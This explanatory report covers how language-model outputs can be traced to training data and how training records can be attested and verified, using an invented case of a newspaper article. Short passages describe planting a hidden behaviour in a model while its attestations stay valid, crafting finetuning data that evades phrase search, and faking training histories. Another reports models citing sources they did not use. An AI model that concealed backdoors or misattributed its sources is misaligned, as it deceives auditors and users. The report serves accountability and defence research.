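# Tracing the Outputs of AI Models to Their Training Data as a Tool for Accountability

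## The four questions behind tracing, and the access each one needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from its training data, a very large collection of existing writing. Tracing starts from an answer the model has produced and looks for the training sources behind it, meaning the documents, datasets or examples that the developer used at any stage of training. The results matter to copyright owners. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) report more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. Tracing also matters to auditors and regulators, since harmful behaviour may come from particular training texts, and to people who write tests for models, because a test measures little if its questions were in the training data.

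In an invented case used throughout, someone asks a chatbot about a flood and gets a 120-word answer. Fourteen consecutive words of the answer also appear in an article in a newspaper, the Courier. Before the developer trained the model, 40 other websites had copied that article. The Courier's editor wants to know whether the answer came from the newspaper.

### How training turns text into weights

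Training software splits each text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that start out close to random and change during training.

Take the sentence "The river burst its banks", and suppose that after "its" the model gives "banks" a probability of 0.2. The loss, a measure of how far the prediction missed, is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.1. The software then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which a small change in it would raise or lower the loss. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

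new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Each step usually uses the average gradient of a large batch of passages, and a training run consists of many steps.

Developers train models in stages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a current sequence for a Swiss family of open models. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns to predict the next token. The original models trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and the smaller of the two new models then trained on another 4 trillion tokens of text, images and audio. Post-training followed: supervised finetuning on example answers, reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that software can check, and alignment with preferences between better and worse answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an American family of open models,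 lists similar stages, with "midtraining" between the main pre-training run and the later stages. The Courier's article could have entered at any of these stages, in a bulk download of web pages or inside a finetuning example that quotes it. It could also have entered indirectly, in training text that an older model generated.

When the model answers a question, it computes the probabilities for the next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats with that token added. This calculation doesn't look up any documents. Each weight carries the sum of many small adjustments from many training batches, but it doesn't record which text caused which part of the sum. A developer can deliberately train a model to identify its sources. The method in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gives each pre-training document an identifier and teaches the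 model to produce the identifier along with its answer. Without such training, a model asked "where did you get this?" generates its reply in the same way as any other text, and may name a source that had nothing to do with the answer.

### Why a link under the answer is something else

Many chatbots show links, which usually come from retrieval. After the user asks a question, the system searches the web or a document store and adds the pages it finds to the model's input. This does not change the model's weights, and a retrieved page may have been published after the model was trained. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attributions, such as these links, which identify sources that support a statement, from contributive attributions, which identify training sources that helped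 to cause it.

The answer may not even have come from the linked page. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this in *Cited but Unused*, using five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and Llama 3.1 8B. They took questions that a model had answered with the help of retrieved passages, replaced a fact such as a date with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. If the model repeated the original fact, it had drawn it from its weights. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model. The figures also depend on the set-up (for one model the rate rose from 4.6% to 16.3% as the false dates moved further from the true ones), so they are better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens in general. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims drawn from the weights still carried a citation. A link to the Courier under the flood answer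 therefore wouldn't settle the editor's question, and neither would the lack of one.

### Four questions under one word

People who ask where an output came from may want to know any of four things:

1. Occurrence: do the words of the output occur in the training data?
2. Membership: was a given work in the training data?
3. Influence: did that work change the output?
4. Record: is the developer's account of its training data true?

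Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, make nearly the same distinctions between similarity to existing text, causal influence, and use in any capacity, and they warn that similarity does not show that the model relied on the similar text. The record question comes from a different line of research. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, ask how a trainer can convince a verifier that certain data produced a certain set of weights. The other three questions depend on this one, because anyone who searches a developer's files trusts that they are the files the developer used.

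Suppose the 14 words are "police urged residents to move to higher ground as the river continued to rise". The Courier printed them, but other papers probably did too, about other floods. A search of the training data will find them, but we would learn almost nothing about the Courier from the match. Similarly, when the software developer Simon Willison asked Olmo 3 about himself, the search panel beside the answer highlighted training documents that shared phrases with it, but none of them had anything to do with him.

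The membership question depends on what counts as the work. If the developer's crawler skipped the Courier's website but collected some of the 40 copies, a provenance record (a statement of where the data came from) that lists no material from the Courier's site would be accurate, even though the article is in the training data. Researchers often decide membership by overlap. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) counts a text as a member if it shares at least one run of *n* tokens with the training data, so the answer depends on the choice of *n*.

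Influence depends on a counterfactual, namely what the model would have produced had its training data been different. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the standard of comparison as removing a training example, retraining, and measuring what changes. This can mislead when the data contains copies. *Integrated Influence* (2025) points out that removing one example suppresses only the information unique to it, while whatever it shares with other examples stays in the data. Removing only the Courier's own page leaves up to 40 copies, so the flood answer will very probably stay the same, and the page will show no measurable effect even though it was in the training data. If all the copies are removed as well, the 14 words may well disappear. Both results are correct, but they apply to different counterfactuals, and a developer's lawyer and a newspaper's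 lawyer can be expected to prefer different ones.

Even removing every copy of a passage from the training data may not stop a model from producing it. Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word when given the first half. They deleted every full copy of those passages from the training data, then trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Some of these had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, and others were predictable, such as counting sequences. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. So a model can reproduce a passage word for word without having trained on that exact passage, though it has usually trained on something close to it.

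An answer can also depend on an article without repeating its wording. The remaining 106 words of the flood answer might report, in new wording, a fact that only the Courier's reporter had uncovered. A phrase search would not connect that fact to the article, but a model retrained without the article and its copies might not produce the fact.

### Present, and reproducible

Memorisation is narrower than membership. A model has memorised a training text if its weights encode the text in such a way that the model can reproduce it, and extraction means getting that text out through the model's outputs. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, explain why a long reproduction is strong evidence of memorisation. Even a model that gives each correct token a probability of 90% will produce a given run of 50 tokens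 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). A model that reproduces long runs much more often than that has almost certainly memorised them. For 14 tokens the figure is 23%, so a match as short as the Courier's is much weaker evidence.

Most works in the training data never reach this state, at least by the measure Cooper and colleagues used. They tested 14 models on 200 books from a collection known to be in several models' training data, and most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for some titles. They extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from it, starting with the book's first few words. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* states that the company's models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". This is a fair description of the file format, since a model does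 not contain a folder of articles. Lemley and Cooper likewise describe the weights as a store of statistical relationships, but they add that for some works these relationships are strong enough for the model to generate the work, as the Llama result shows.

### What an investigator can get hold of

Which of the four questions an outsider can answer depends mostly on access. Papers define the usual terms, black-box, grey-box and white-box access, differently, so it is safer to name exactly what the outsider can access. In its table of access levels, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts weights under white-box access and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) includes training data in white-box access, and its grey-box access covers the logs and prompts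 of a company that has deployed someone else's model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access covers token probabilities and some of the model's internal states.

With a text-only interface, the Courier can ask the model questions and record the answers. Token probabilities measure how strongly the model predicts each token of the article, so they can show whether the text is suspiciously easy for it to predict, even if it never outputs that text. With the weights, an investigator can compute gradients and run the model on fixed settings without the risk that the provider will change it. With the training data, an investigator can search the data directly. With training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at various points in training), an investigator can test whether the data on file could have produced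 the finished model.

| Question | In the Courier case | Access needed | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Do the 14 words stand anywhere in the training data? | Training data, or a search index of it | Phrase search |
| Membership | Was the article, or the Courier's own page, in the data? | Training data for a direct answer; text output or token probabilities for an inference | Search of the data; membership inference, which tests the model's behaviour; extraction |
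| Influence | Would the answer have been different without the article? | Training data and weights; also the training code and computing power for a full retraining | Retraining without the article; influence scores, which estimate the result of doing so |
| Record | Did the developer train on the data it lists? | The record, with training data, logs and checkpoints to test it against | Attestations (signed statements that others can check); comparison of data with checkpoints |

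Most investigators have little access. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive training data. Even when a model's weights are public, information about its data is often missing. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 items of information about pre-training. The 27 releases that offered weights but little of the material behind them met 5.19 items on average, and none disclosed enough for an outsider to replicate the data. A few fully open projects provide much more. Apertus 1.5 comes with its datasets, code and intermediate checkpoints, and according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, that family comes with training logs as well. Yet Xu and colleagues themselves observe that the most capable models are accessible only through proprietary interfaces. The public record for those models can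 be very general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* names broad categories, such as publicly available data, data from partners and data from users, which are compatible with every version of the Courier story.

### What accountability asks of the evidence

A good guess can be enough for a researcher, but a court or a regulator needs findings that withstand external challenge. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include this requirement in their definition of AI forensics, so the evidence must be reproducible and its handling documented. A provider can update a model without notice, and the same question may then get a different answer. The Courier should therefore start by saving the full exchange, the time and the model version, and repeating the question while it can.

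Others must also know how often the method errs, which for a membership test is described by two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of texts in the training data that the test correctly flags as being there. The false positive rate is the share of texts outside the training data that it wrongly flags. If the Courier tests 20,000 articles, of which 2,000 were in the data, a test with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 1,200 articles correctly and 900 wrongly. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag 18. For this reason, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues for judging tests by their true positive rate at false positive rates of 0.1% or less. Most of the earlier tests examined in the paper did poorly on that measure.

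A low false positive rate is of little use unless someone can demonstrate it. The direct way is to run the test on models that never trained on the article. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that outsiders cannot do this for a large commercial model, because they do not know what its training data contained and cannot afford to train it again without the disputed text.

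Either side may also have reason to deceive. The developer might leave a dataset off its list, and the newspaper might paste half the article into the question and present the continuation as spontaneous. Technical checks can be manipulated too. Liu and colleagues built finetuning datasets that taught a model to complete a chosen text even though no run of *n* tokens from the text appeared in them, so a search for phrases of that length would have found nothing. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust from the company. An auditor can rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and in January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

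## Recording what went into a model: signatures, attestations and bills of materials

A list of training data is weak evidence if the developer can edit it after a complaint arrives. Software companies faced a similar problem earlier, because customers usually can't tell which source code a program came from or whether someone altered it along the way. In the SolarWinds attack, for example, intruders broke into the system that built the company's software and made it add malicious code to each new version. Engineers have since developed tools that record where software came from and reveal later changes to it. AI developers have begun to use the same tools for models and datasets.

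### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the contents of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who recorded a dataset's hash can therefore check later whether a file is identical to that dataset, without having kept a copy.

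A hash doesn't reveal what is in the file, though. If a developer publishes one hash for a crawl of a billion web pages, the Courier cannot tell from it whether the flood article is among them. Publishing a separate hash for every page would help only a little. The newspaper could hash its own article and look for a match, but the hash would be completely different if a copying site had changed the headline or the crawler had stripped out a caption.

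A digital signature ties a hash to a person or organisation. The signer has two matching keys, both long numbers, and keeps one private and publishes the other. A program uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. If someone changes the file afterwards, the check fails.

A thief can sign with a stolen key, and outsiders need to know whose key made a signature. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, addresses these problems with keys that are useful only briefly. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for models. The training software first proves its own identity, or the developer's, through a login service. Sigstore then issues a certificate for that identity, which stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a log that others can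 inspect, so they can still check the signature after the certificate expires. A company that watches the log will also notice if an employee signs a model in its name without permission. Because nobody can add backdated entries without being detected, a developer would find it hard to write a favorable list of training data during a lawsuit and pass it off as an earlier one.

### Statements about how a file came about

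A signature on a model file covers the file and nothing else. A developer who wants to vouch for how the model came about has to sign a statement about it, which is an attestation. Many tools use a format from in-toto, a framework for securing software supply chains. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives a statement three main parts:

- the subject, which identifies the files the statement is about by their hashes;
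- the predicate type, which names the kind of claim, such as a build record or the result of a virus scan;
- the predicate, which contains the claim itself.

Software that reads a statement matches it to a file only by the file's hash. The statement therefore still matches if the model is renamed, and it won't match a different file with the same name.

Claims about origin usually use the predicate from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification. This predicate describes a build, the process that turns source code into a finished program. It records the platform that ran the build, the parameters the user supplied, and the dependencies, which are the files the build needed. For a model, the closest equivalent to a build is a training run, and the hashes of the datasets would go under dependencies.

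The levels in SLSA's Build track describe how hard it is to forge such a record. L0 has no requirements. L1 requires a record, but it may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. At L2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record, which guards against changes after the build. L3 also guards against changes during the build by requiring the platform to keep runs from influencing one another and to keep the signing key away from any steps that users have written.

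Even at L3, SLSA requires only "best effort" for the completeness of the dependency list, where a newspaper would most want certainty, although the list of user-supplied parameters must be complete. SLSA also assumes that the producer is honest, but in a dispute like the Courier's, the producer is the party under suspicion. SLSA can reduce the risk from a rogue insider at a company the customer trusts, but it does not address organisations that deliberately produce malicious software, and it offers no remedy against them for closed-source products.

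### A fine-tuning run, written out

Suppose a small company finetunes an open model to answer questions about floods. It uses two dataset files, one with weather forecasts and one with local news. An example in the news file quotes the Courier's article. The platform that runs the job generates the statement below and signs it. (The hashes are invented and shortened, and plain names replace the web addresses that the format uses.)

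```
_type: in-toto Statement, version 1
subject:
  flood-helper.safetensors       sha256: 9c41...
predicateType: SLSA provenance, version 1
predicate:
  buildDefinition:
    buildType: fine-tuning job, version 1
    externalParameters:
      baseModel: open-model-8b
      datasets: forecasts.jsonl, local-news.jsonl
      passesThroughData: 3
    resolvedDependencies:
      open-model-8b.safetensors  sha256: 51aa...
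      forecasts.jsonl            sha256: e07b...
      local-news.jsonl           sha256: 4f2d...
  runDetails:
    builder:
      id: training-platform-a
    metadata:
      startedOn:  2026-11-03T09:00:00Z
      finishedOn: 2026-11-03T11:40:00Z
```

After the Courier complains, someone at the company deletes the quotation from `local-news.jsonl` and gives an auditor the edited file, the model and the signed statement. The edited file has a new hash, b83c...

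The auditor follows the order of checks in SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification. The signature is valid because nobody has changed the statement, and the hash of the model file matches the subject. The predicate type is the expected one, and the auditor trusts this platform. The build type and parameters are also as expected, since the file names have stayed the same. The last check fails when the auditor hashes each dependency and finds b83c... instead of the 4f2d... in the statement. This check is optional in SLSA, so an auditor who did only the standard checks would have accepted the edited dataset.

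The mismatch proves that the auditor's file differs from the one the platform recorded. It doesn't show what changed, and saving the file with different line endings would have caused the same mismatch. To find the missing quotation, the auditor needs the original file, so a rule requiring developers to keep their data matters as much as the hash.

Other kinds of tampering make other checks fail:

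| What the company does | Signature | Hash of the model | Hashes of the listed datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a dataset after the run | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Edits a dataset, then edits the statement to match | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Retrains on the edited dataset and shows the old statement | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Trains on a third dataset that never enters the statement | Passes | Passes | Passes |

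The case in the bottom row could happen even on an honest platform, if the training script downloads the third dataset itself and the platform fails to notice. Later checks on the signed record will not reveal the omission. A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement may have been false or incomplete from the start.

### Signing models and datasets

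The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) explains that until then, people who downloaded a model from a public hub such as Hugging Face had no indication that it matched what its developer had trained. It recommends checking the signature whenever someone uploads the model, deploys it or builds another model from it.

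A model usually consists of several files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to sign them together, using a separate signature file that lists the hash of every file in the bundle, with one signature over the whole list. The bundle can include datasets as well as weights, but a signature over both shows only that the developer published them together, not that the model was trained on those datasets. When the specification came out, fields for the sources of training data were still being planned.

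News organisations and camera makers use a different standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A C2PA credential contains statements about a file's origin, a hash that binds them to the file's contents, and a signature. It can also list the items that went into the file as "ingredients". The standard began with photographs and other media but also allows credentials for datasets and models. In principle, a chain of credentials could lead from a model through a dataset to a signed article. In the flood case, the chain would probably break at the 40 websites, which copied the Courier's words but had no reason to copy its credential.

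### Bills of materials

An attestation usually covers one step, while a bill of materials is an inventory of the whole product. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies from more than a dozen other countries, compares this inventory to a list of ingredients. Companies mainly use it in emergencies. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used software library, a company with good inventories can search them to find which of its products contain that library.

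The two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) reports that few developers use them, partly because the tools are immature and someone has to update the lists by hand.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which sets out what such an inventory should contain. Ten of its elements concern datasets, including those used for finetuning and evaluation:

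| Element | What it records |
|---|---|
| Name | The name its creator gave the dataset |
| Description | Its intended use, such as pre-training or evaluation |
| Content | Its subject matter and file format |
| Identifier | An address or code that picks out this dataset alone |
| Hash | The hash of the dataset file |
| Provenance | Sources, creator, collection method, and steps such as filtering and labelling; for synthetic data, how the creator generated it |
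| Statistical properties | Measures such as the mean and variance, where relevant |
| Sensitivity | Whether it includes personal, copyright-protected or otherwise sensitive data |
| Dependency relationship | The software used to make and maintain it, and any dataset it largely derives from |
| Licence | A link to the terms of use |

All ten are voluntary, as is everything else in the document. The working group adds that some jurisdictions may require some of the same information by law. Disclosure laws for training data are one example. CISA's document creates no new requirements either. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to draw up a software bill of materials, but this requirement covers software components, not training datasets.

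Even with all ten elements filled in, the entries could be as general as OpenAI's public summary. "Public web pages, collected by crawler" would be a reasonable entry under provenance, but it would not help the Courier, because the elements describe datasets and the newspaper is asking about one document. The hash and the identifier are more useful because an auditor with access can use them to request a particular file and confirm that the developer has provided the right one.

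### Who fills in the record

Someone still has to enter the facts correctly. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) checked how well people had done this for 1,858 datasets in 44 popular finetuning collections. For each dataset, annotators looked for the licence its creators had given to the data, not the accompanying code, and compared it with the licence shown on hosting sites. The sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, a share the team's own search reduced to 30%. Where Hugging Face did give a licence, 66% of those analysed were in a different category of use from the creators' own, often a more permissive one, so data meant only for research could appear to be open to commercial use.

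These figures date from 2023 and concern finetuning data, so they don't measure the state of records today. But the cause behind them, repeated repackaging by people who did not create the data, also matters for signed records. If a developer copies a wrong licence from a hosting site into a bill of materials and signs it, every check on the signature will pass. Even a correctly recorded licence may not establish permission to use the data because, as Mahari and colleagues point out, it presupposes that the dataset's creator had rights in the data. Someone who scraped the Courier's article could release it in a dataset under generous terms that the Courier never agreed to.

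Vandendriessche and colleagues try to take the developer out of the recording process with a platform called AIBoMGen. A user uploads a model, a dataset and the settings for a training run. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, records the settings and software environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs both an in-toto attestation and a CycloneDX bill of materials. A later user can upload a file to have the platform compare its hash with the recorded one. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Those were small jobs on a single machine, and hashing takes longer for larger datasets, but the added time would probably remain small compared with the training time.

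Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype accepts only classification and regression tasks on tables and images, in one programming framework (TensorFlow), so nobody could use it as it stands to train a chatbot. It also accepts a deliberately poisoned dataset as long as the format is valid. Anyone who relies on the record must trust the platform's operator instead of the developer. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service.

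Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate for companies that receive models. It examines each model or dataset before it enters a trusted system, then allows, quarantines or blocks it. The gate checks for signed claims about the training run, including the hashes of the datasets and the policy for sampling from them. The sampling policy matters because a run may use only part of a listed dataset, so the Courier's article could be in the dataset without having been used in training. The gate also bars file formats that can execute code when opened, and limits the network and file access of whatever it lets through. In one worked example, it quarantines a downloaded model that has no signing identity and is in an unsafe format, and notes what is missing. So far this is a design with a plan for testing it, and Tan and colleagues don't assume that suppliers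 will provide signed records. The gate could help accountability because developers would have a commercial reason to supply dataset hashes if buyers turned away models without them.

### Finding the faulty ingredient

Comparing a bill of materials to a list of ingredients implies that someone who finds a bad ingredient can trace the products that contain it. For AI, such tracing has already failed in an important case. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. But *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that nobody could list those models, because no system linked the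 dataset to what developers had made from it.

Better bills of materials would help with that problem. Cesarano and Monperrus doubt that current formats are adequate. They argue that in-toto and SLSA can represent only products with a single parent, while a model may descend from several datasets and older models. That seems too harsh on SLSA, whose dependency field holds any number of inputs, as the fine-tuning example shows. They are more persuasive about the links between organisations. A dataset's publisher, the company that trains a model on it and the company that finetunes that model each keep their own records and have commercial and legal reasons not to share them.

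The comparison no longer holds once the investigator has found the dataset. A faulty library has an identifiable function, and engineers can often replace it without changing the rest of the program. A dataset has no separate place in a model's weights, so no entry in the inventory corresponds to one behaviour. Even a perfect bill of materials could establish only that a model trained on a crawl containing the Courier's article, not that the article produced the 14 words.

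### Rebuilding the product to check the record

Software can also have reproducible builds, which are the strongest safeguard because they don't depend on trusting the producer. If a build is reproducible, anyone can take the published source code, repeat the build and compare hashes. A match confirms that the program came from that code. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, are reproducible in continuous tests.

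Liu and Tsai asked whether the same check works for quantisation, a late step in preparing a model for use. Many people who run models on their own computers use quantised versions, which store each weight in less space, often about 4 bits instead of 16. These smaller files usually come from a third party, so the developer's signature, if there is one, covers the original weights but not the file that runs. The third party can sign its file too, but that proves only who published it, since a dishonest publisher could sign an altered model. To confirm that the smaller file was made from the original weights, someone has to repeat the quantisation and get the same result.

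In October 2026 Liu and Tsai reported on the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. Two had no suitable file, and none of the other 198 recorded enough about how the publisher made the file for an outsider to rebuild it bit for bit. This is partly because the format has no field for details such as the compiler, the program that prepares the quantisation software to run. Nineteen of the accompanying descriptions named the release of the quantisation software.

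Some of the files could be reproduced, however, with more information. Liu and Tsai took eight from four repositories with unusually good documentation, and could rebuild only one from the published information. They then supplied two missing details: how the compiler had rounded certain calculations, and how many bits the publisher had given to each part of the model. With these, seven of the eight matched exactly on x86 processors, the usual kind in desktop computers, and five on the ARM processors they tested. They never found the right settings for the eighth, which came from an older release. The publisher's calibration file, a set of statistics that guides the quantisation, also has to be available. When they recomputed it from the same text, the new file was slightly different, which changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the rebuilt model.

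These differences don't necessarily affect what the model writes. In one test, two versions that differed because of the rounding setting were about equally good at predicting text. The differences still matter for evidence. If the Courier's editor obtained the 14 words from a quantised model on a laptop, the developer could reply that it never released that file, and the newspaper would have trouble proving the connection. Publishers of quantised models could remedy this with little effort by recording a few settings and the hash of the calibration file.

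Training is much harder to repeat. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can affect the answer. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The processors that train models add up huge quantities of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the differences compound over millions of steps. Developers can force a fixed order on fixed hardware, with some loss of speed, so Cesarano and Monperrus's description of training as inherently non-reproducible is a little too strong. But an outsider with different machines will rarely get identical weights.

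An honest repetition of the training run would therefore produce a different hash, so a mismatch does not reveal tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of an attacker who takes over a training cluster and plants a hidden behaviour in the model. The cluster still signs the usual valid attestations, and nobody can expose the fraud by training the model again and comparing hashes. They propose that outsiders repeat and compare the steps that do give identical results, such as cleaning the data and, with the right settings, quantisation. Outsiders would need other evidence that the training run itself took place as stated.

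## Checking that the training record is true

Suppose a developer has signed a record that it says lists every dataset it used, and the Courier's article is in none of them. Before relying on the record, an auditor needs to know that the developer trained the model on all of the listed data and nothing else. The newspaper's complaint depends on whether the developer used unlisted data, and ruling that out is much harder than confirming that it used the listed data.

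An auditor can check whether a model trained on a listed text by looking for the text's effects on the model. If the data is unlisted, the auditor doesn't know what to look for. The Courier could supply its own article, but not the rewritten copies it has never seen. To rule out unlisted data in general, the auditor has to account for every change to the weights during training.

### Replaying parts of the run

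Researchers introduced proof of learning in 2021 so that a developer could show it had trained a model itself, for example in an ownership dispute. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. An auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data listed for the next segment, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. Rounding differences prevent an exact match, so the auditor measures the error relative to how far the weights moved between the two checkpoints. If they moved a distance of 10 and the retrained weights end up 0.1 away from the saved ones, the error is 1%. The auditor accepts errors below a chosen limit.

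Other researchers soon found ways to fake such a history. A dishonest developer can start from weights close to those of the finished model, or construct artificial training texts that push the weights in a chosen direction. The developer can also join the early checkpoints of one run to the late checkpoints of another, which hides whatever data the second run used before the join.

Choi and colleagues designed their 2023 protocol, proof of training data, to stop these attacks. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes into a single number, and uses that number to generate both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one text changes both. The developer therefore can't choose convenient starting weights. It also can't tailor a text to a particular moment in training, because it must fix all the texts before it knows when each one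 will be used.

The protocol also uses temporary overfitting. Just after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text unusually well, but the effect fades. Choi and colleagues scored this effect by subtracting the model's loss on the text from its average loss on texts held back from training. If the held-back texts have an average loss of 3.3 and the training text has a loss of 3.1, the score is 0.2. In an accurate record, the average score for each segment's texts peaks at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. This pattern appeared in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and in Pythia models with up to 1 billion, but not in made-up checkpoints. The scores also revealed that a GPT-2 run had skipped only 5% of its listed texts. Testing 1% of the texts in each segment was enough, and took about 1.3% of the computing power used for training.

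Unlisted data was harder to detect. Choi and colleagues secretly expanded one segment, adding either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more data in the form of computer code from another source. The overfitting test showed no difference because it examined only listed texts. Retraining the segment revealed the additions, and an unusually large change in the weights showed which segment to retrain. But the method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet detect copyright violations. A single newspaper article among billions of tokens would be far too small to detect.

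The auditor also needs the developer's confidential data and weights, and hardware that can repeat part of the training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes doing the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust. The developer would report only hashes at first, and later bring the matching data and weights into the cluster.

### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. A developer can use one to prove how it trained a model while keeping its data private. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) write in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that existing proofs of training cover the entire process, from a fixed dataset and a random seed to the final model.

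The developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the starting weights. These are short fingerprints, like hashes, that it can't later attach to different contents. It then expresses each training step as a huge set of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy them all. The auditor can verify this proof without checking every equation. Many of the equations are long sums, and a technique called sumcheck can test a sum of about a billion terms (2^30) in 30 short rounds. In each round the auditor sends a random number, and if the developer's sum is wrong, at least one of its answers will almost certainly be inconsistent.

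If such proofs cover every step from known starting weights to the finished model, the developer can't have trained it on undeclared data. The auditor must still find out whether the article is in the committed dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that could help. The developer proves that training on its committed data produced its committed weights, and later answers auditors' queries with further proofs.

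The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system that proves full training, takes about 15 minutes per training iteration on a small image-recognition model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains one reason: AI chips are built for quick calculations with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems need exact arithmetic on numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For language models, researchers have therefore tried to prove less than full training.

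*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) present ways to prove that the steps of adapter finetuning, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, were done correctly. The second paper's method also proves that each batch came from the committed dataset and followed declared rules, such as a quota for each language. Neither method covers how the original model was trained. If the Courier's article was in the pre-training data, a developer could still produce a valid proof that its finetuning did not use the article.

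*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a method in which an authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of a dataset. The developer finetunes a model on the data and calculates how much each weight changed. Software derives pseudorandom numbers from secret values tied to the signed description, multiplies them by the weight changes and adds up the results. The developer then proves that this sum is correct, without proving any training steps.

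Namazi and colleagues argue that this gives statistical assurance that the model was exposed to the dataset. However, the sum can be calculated for any set of weight changes, so a developer that had finetuned on different data could apparently combine the resulting weight changes with the signed description and pass the same checks. Even if the proof established exposure to the approved dataset, it wouldn't rule out exposure to the Courier too.

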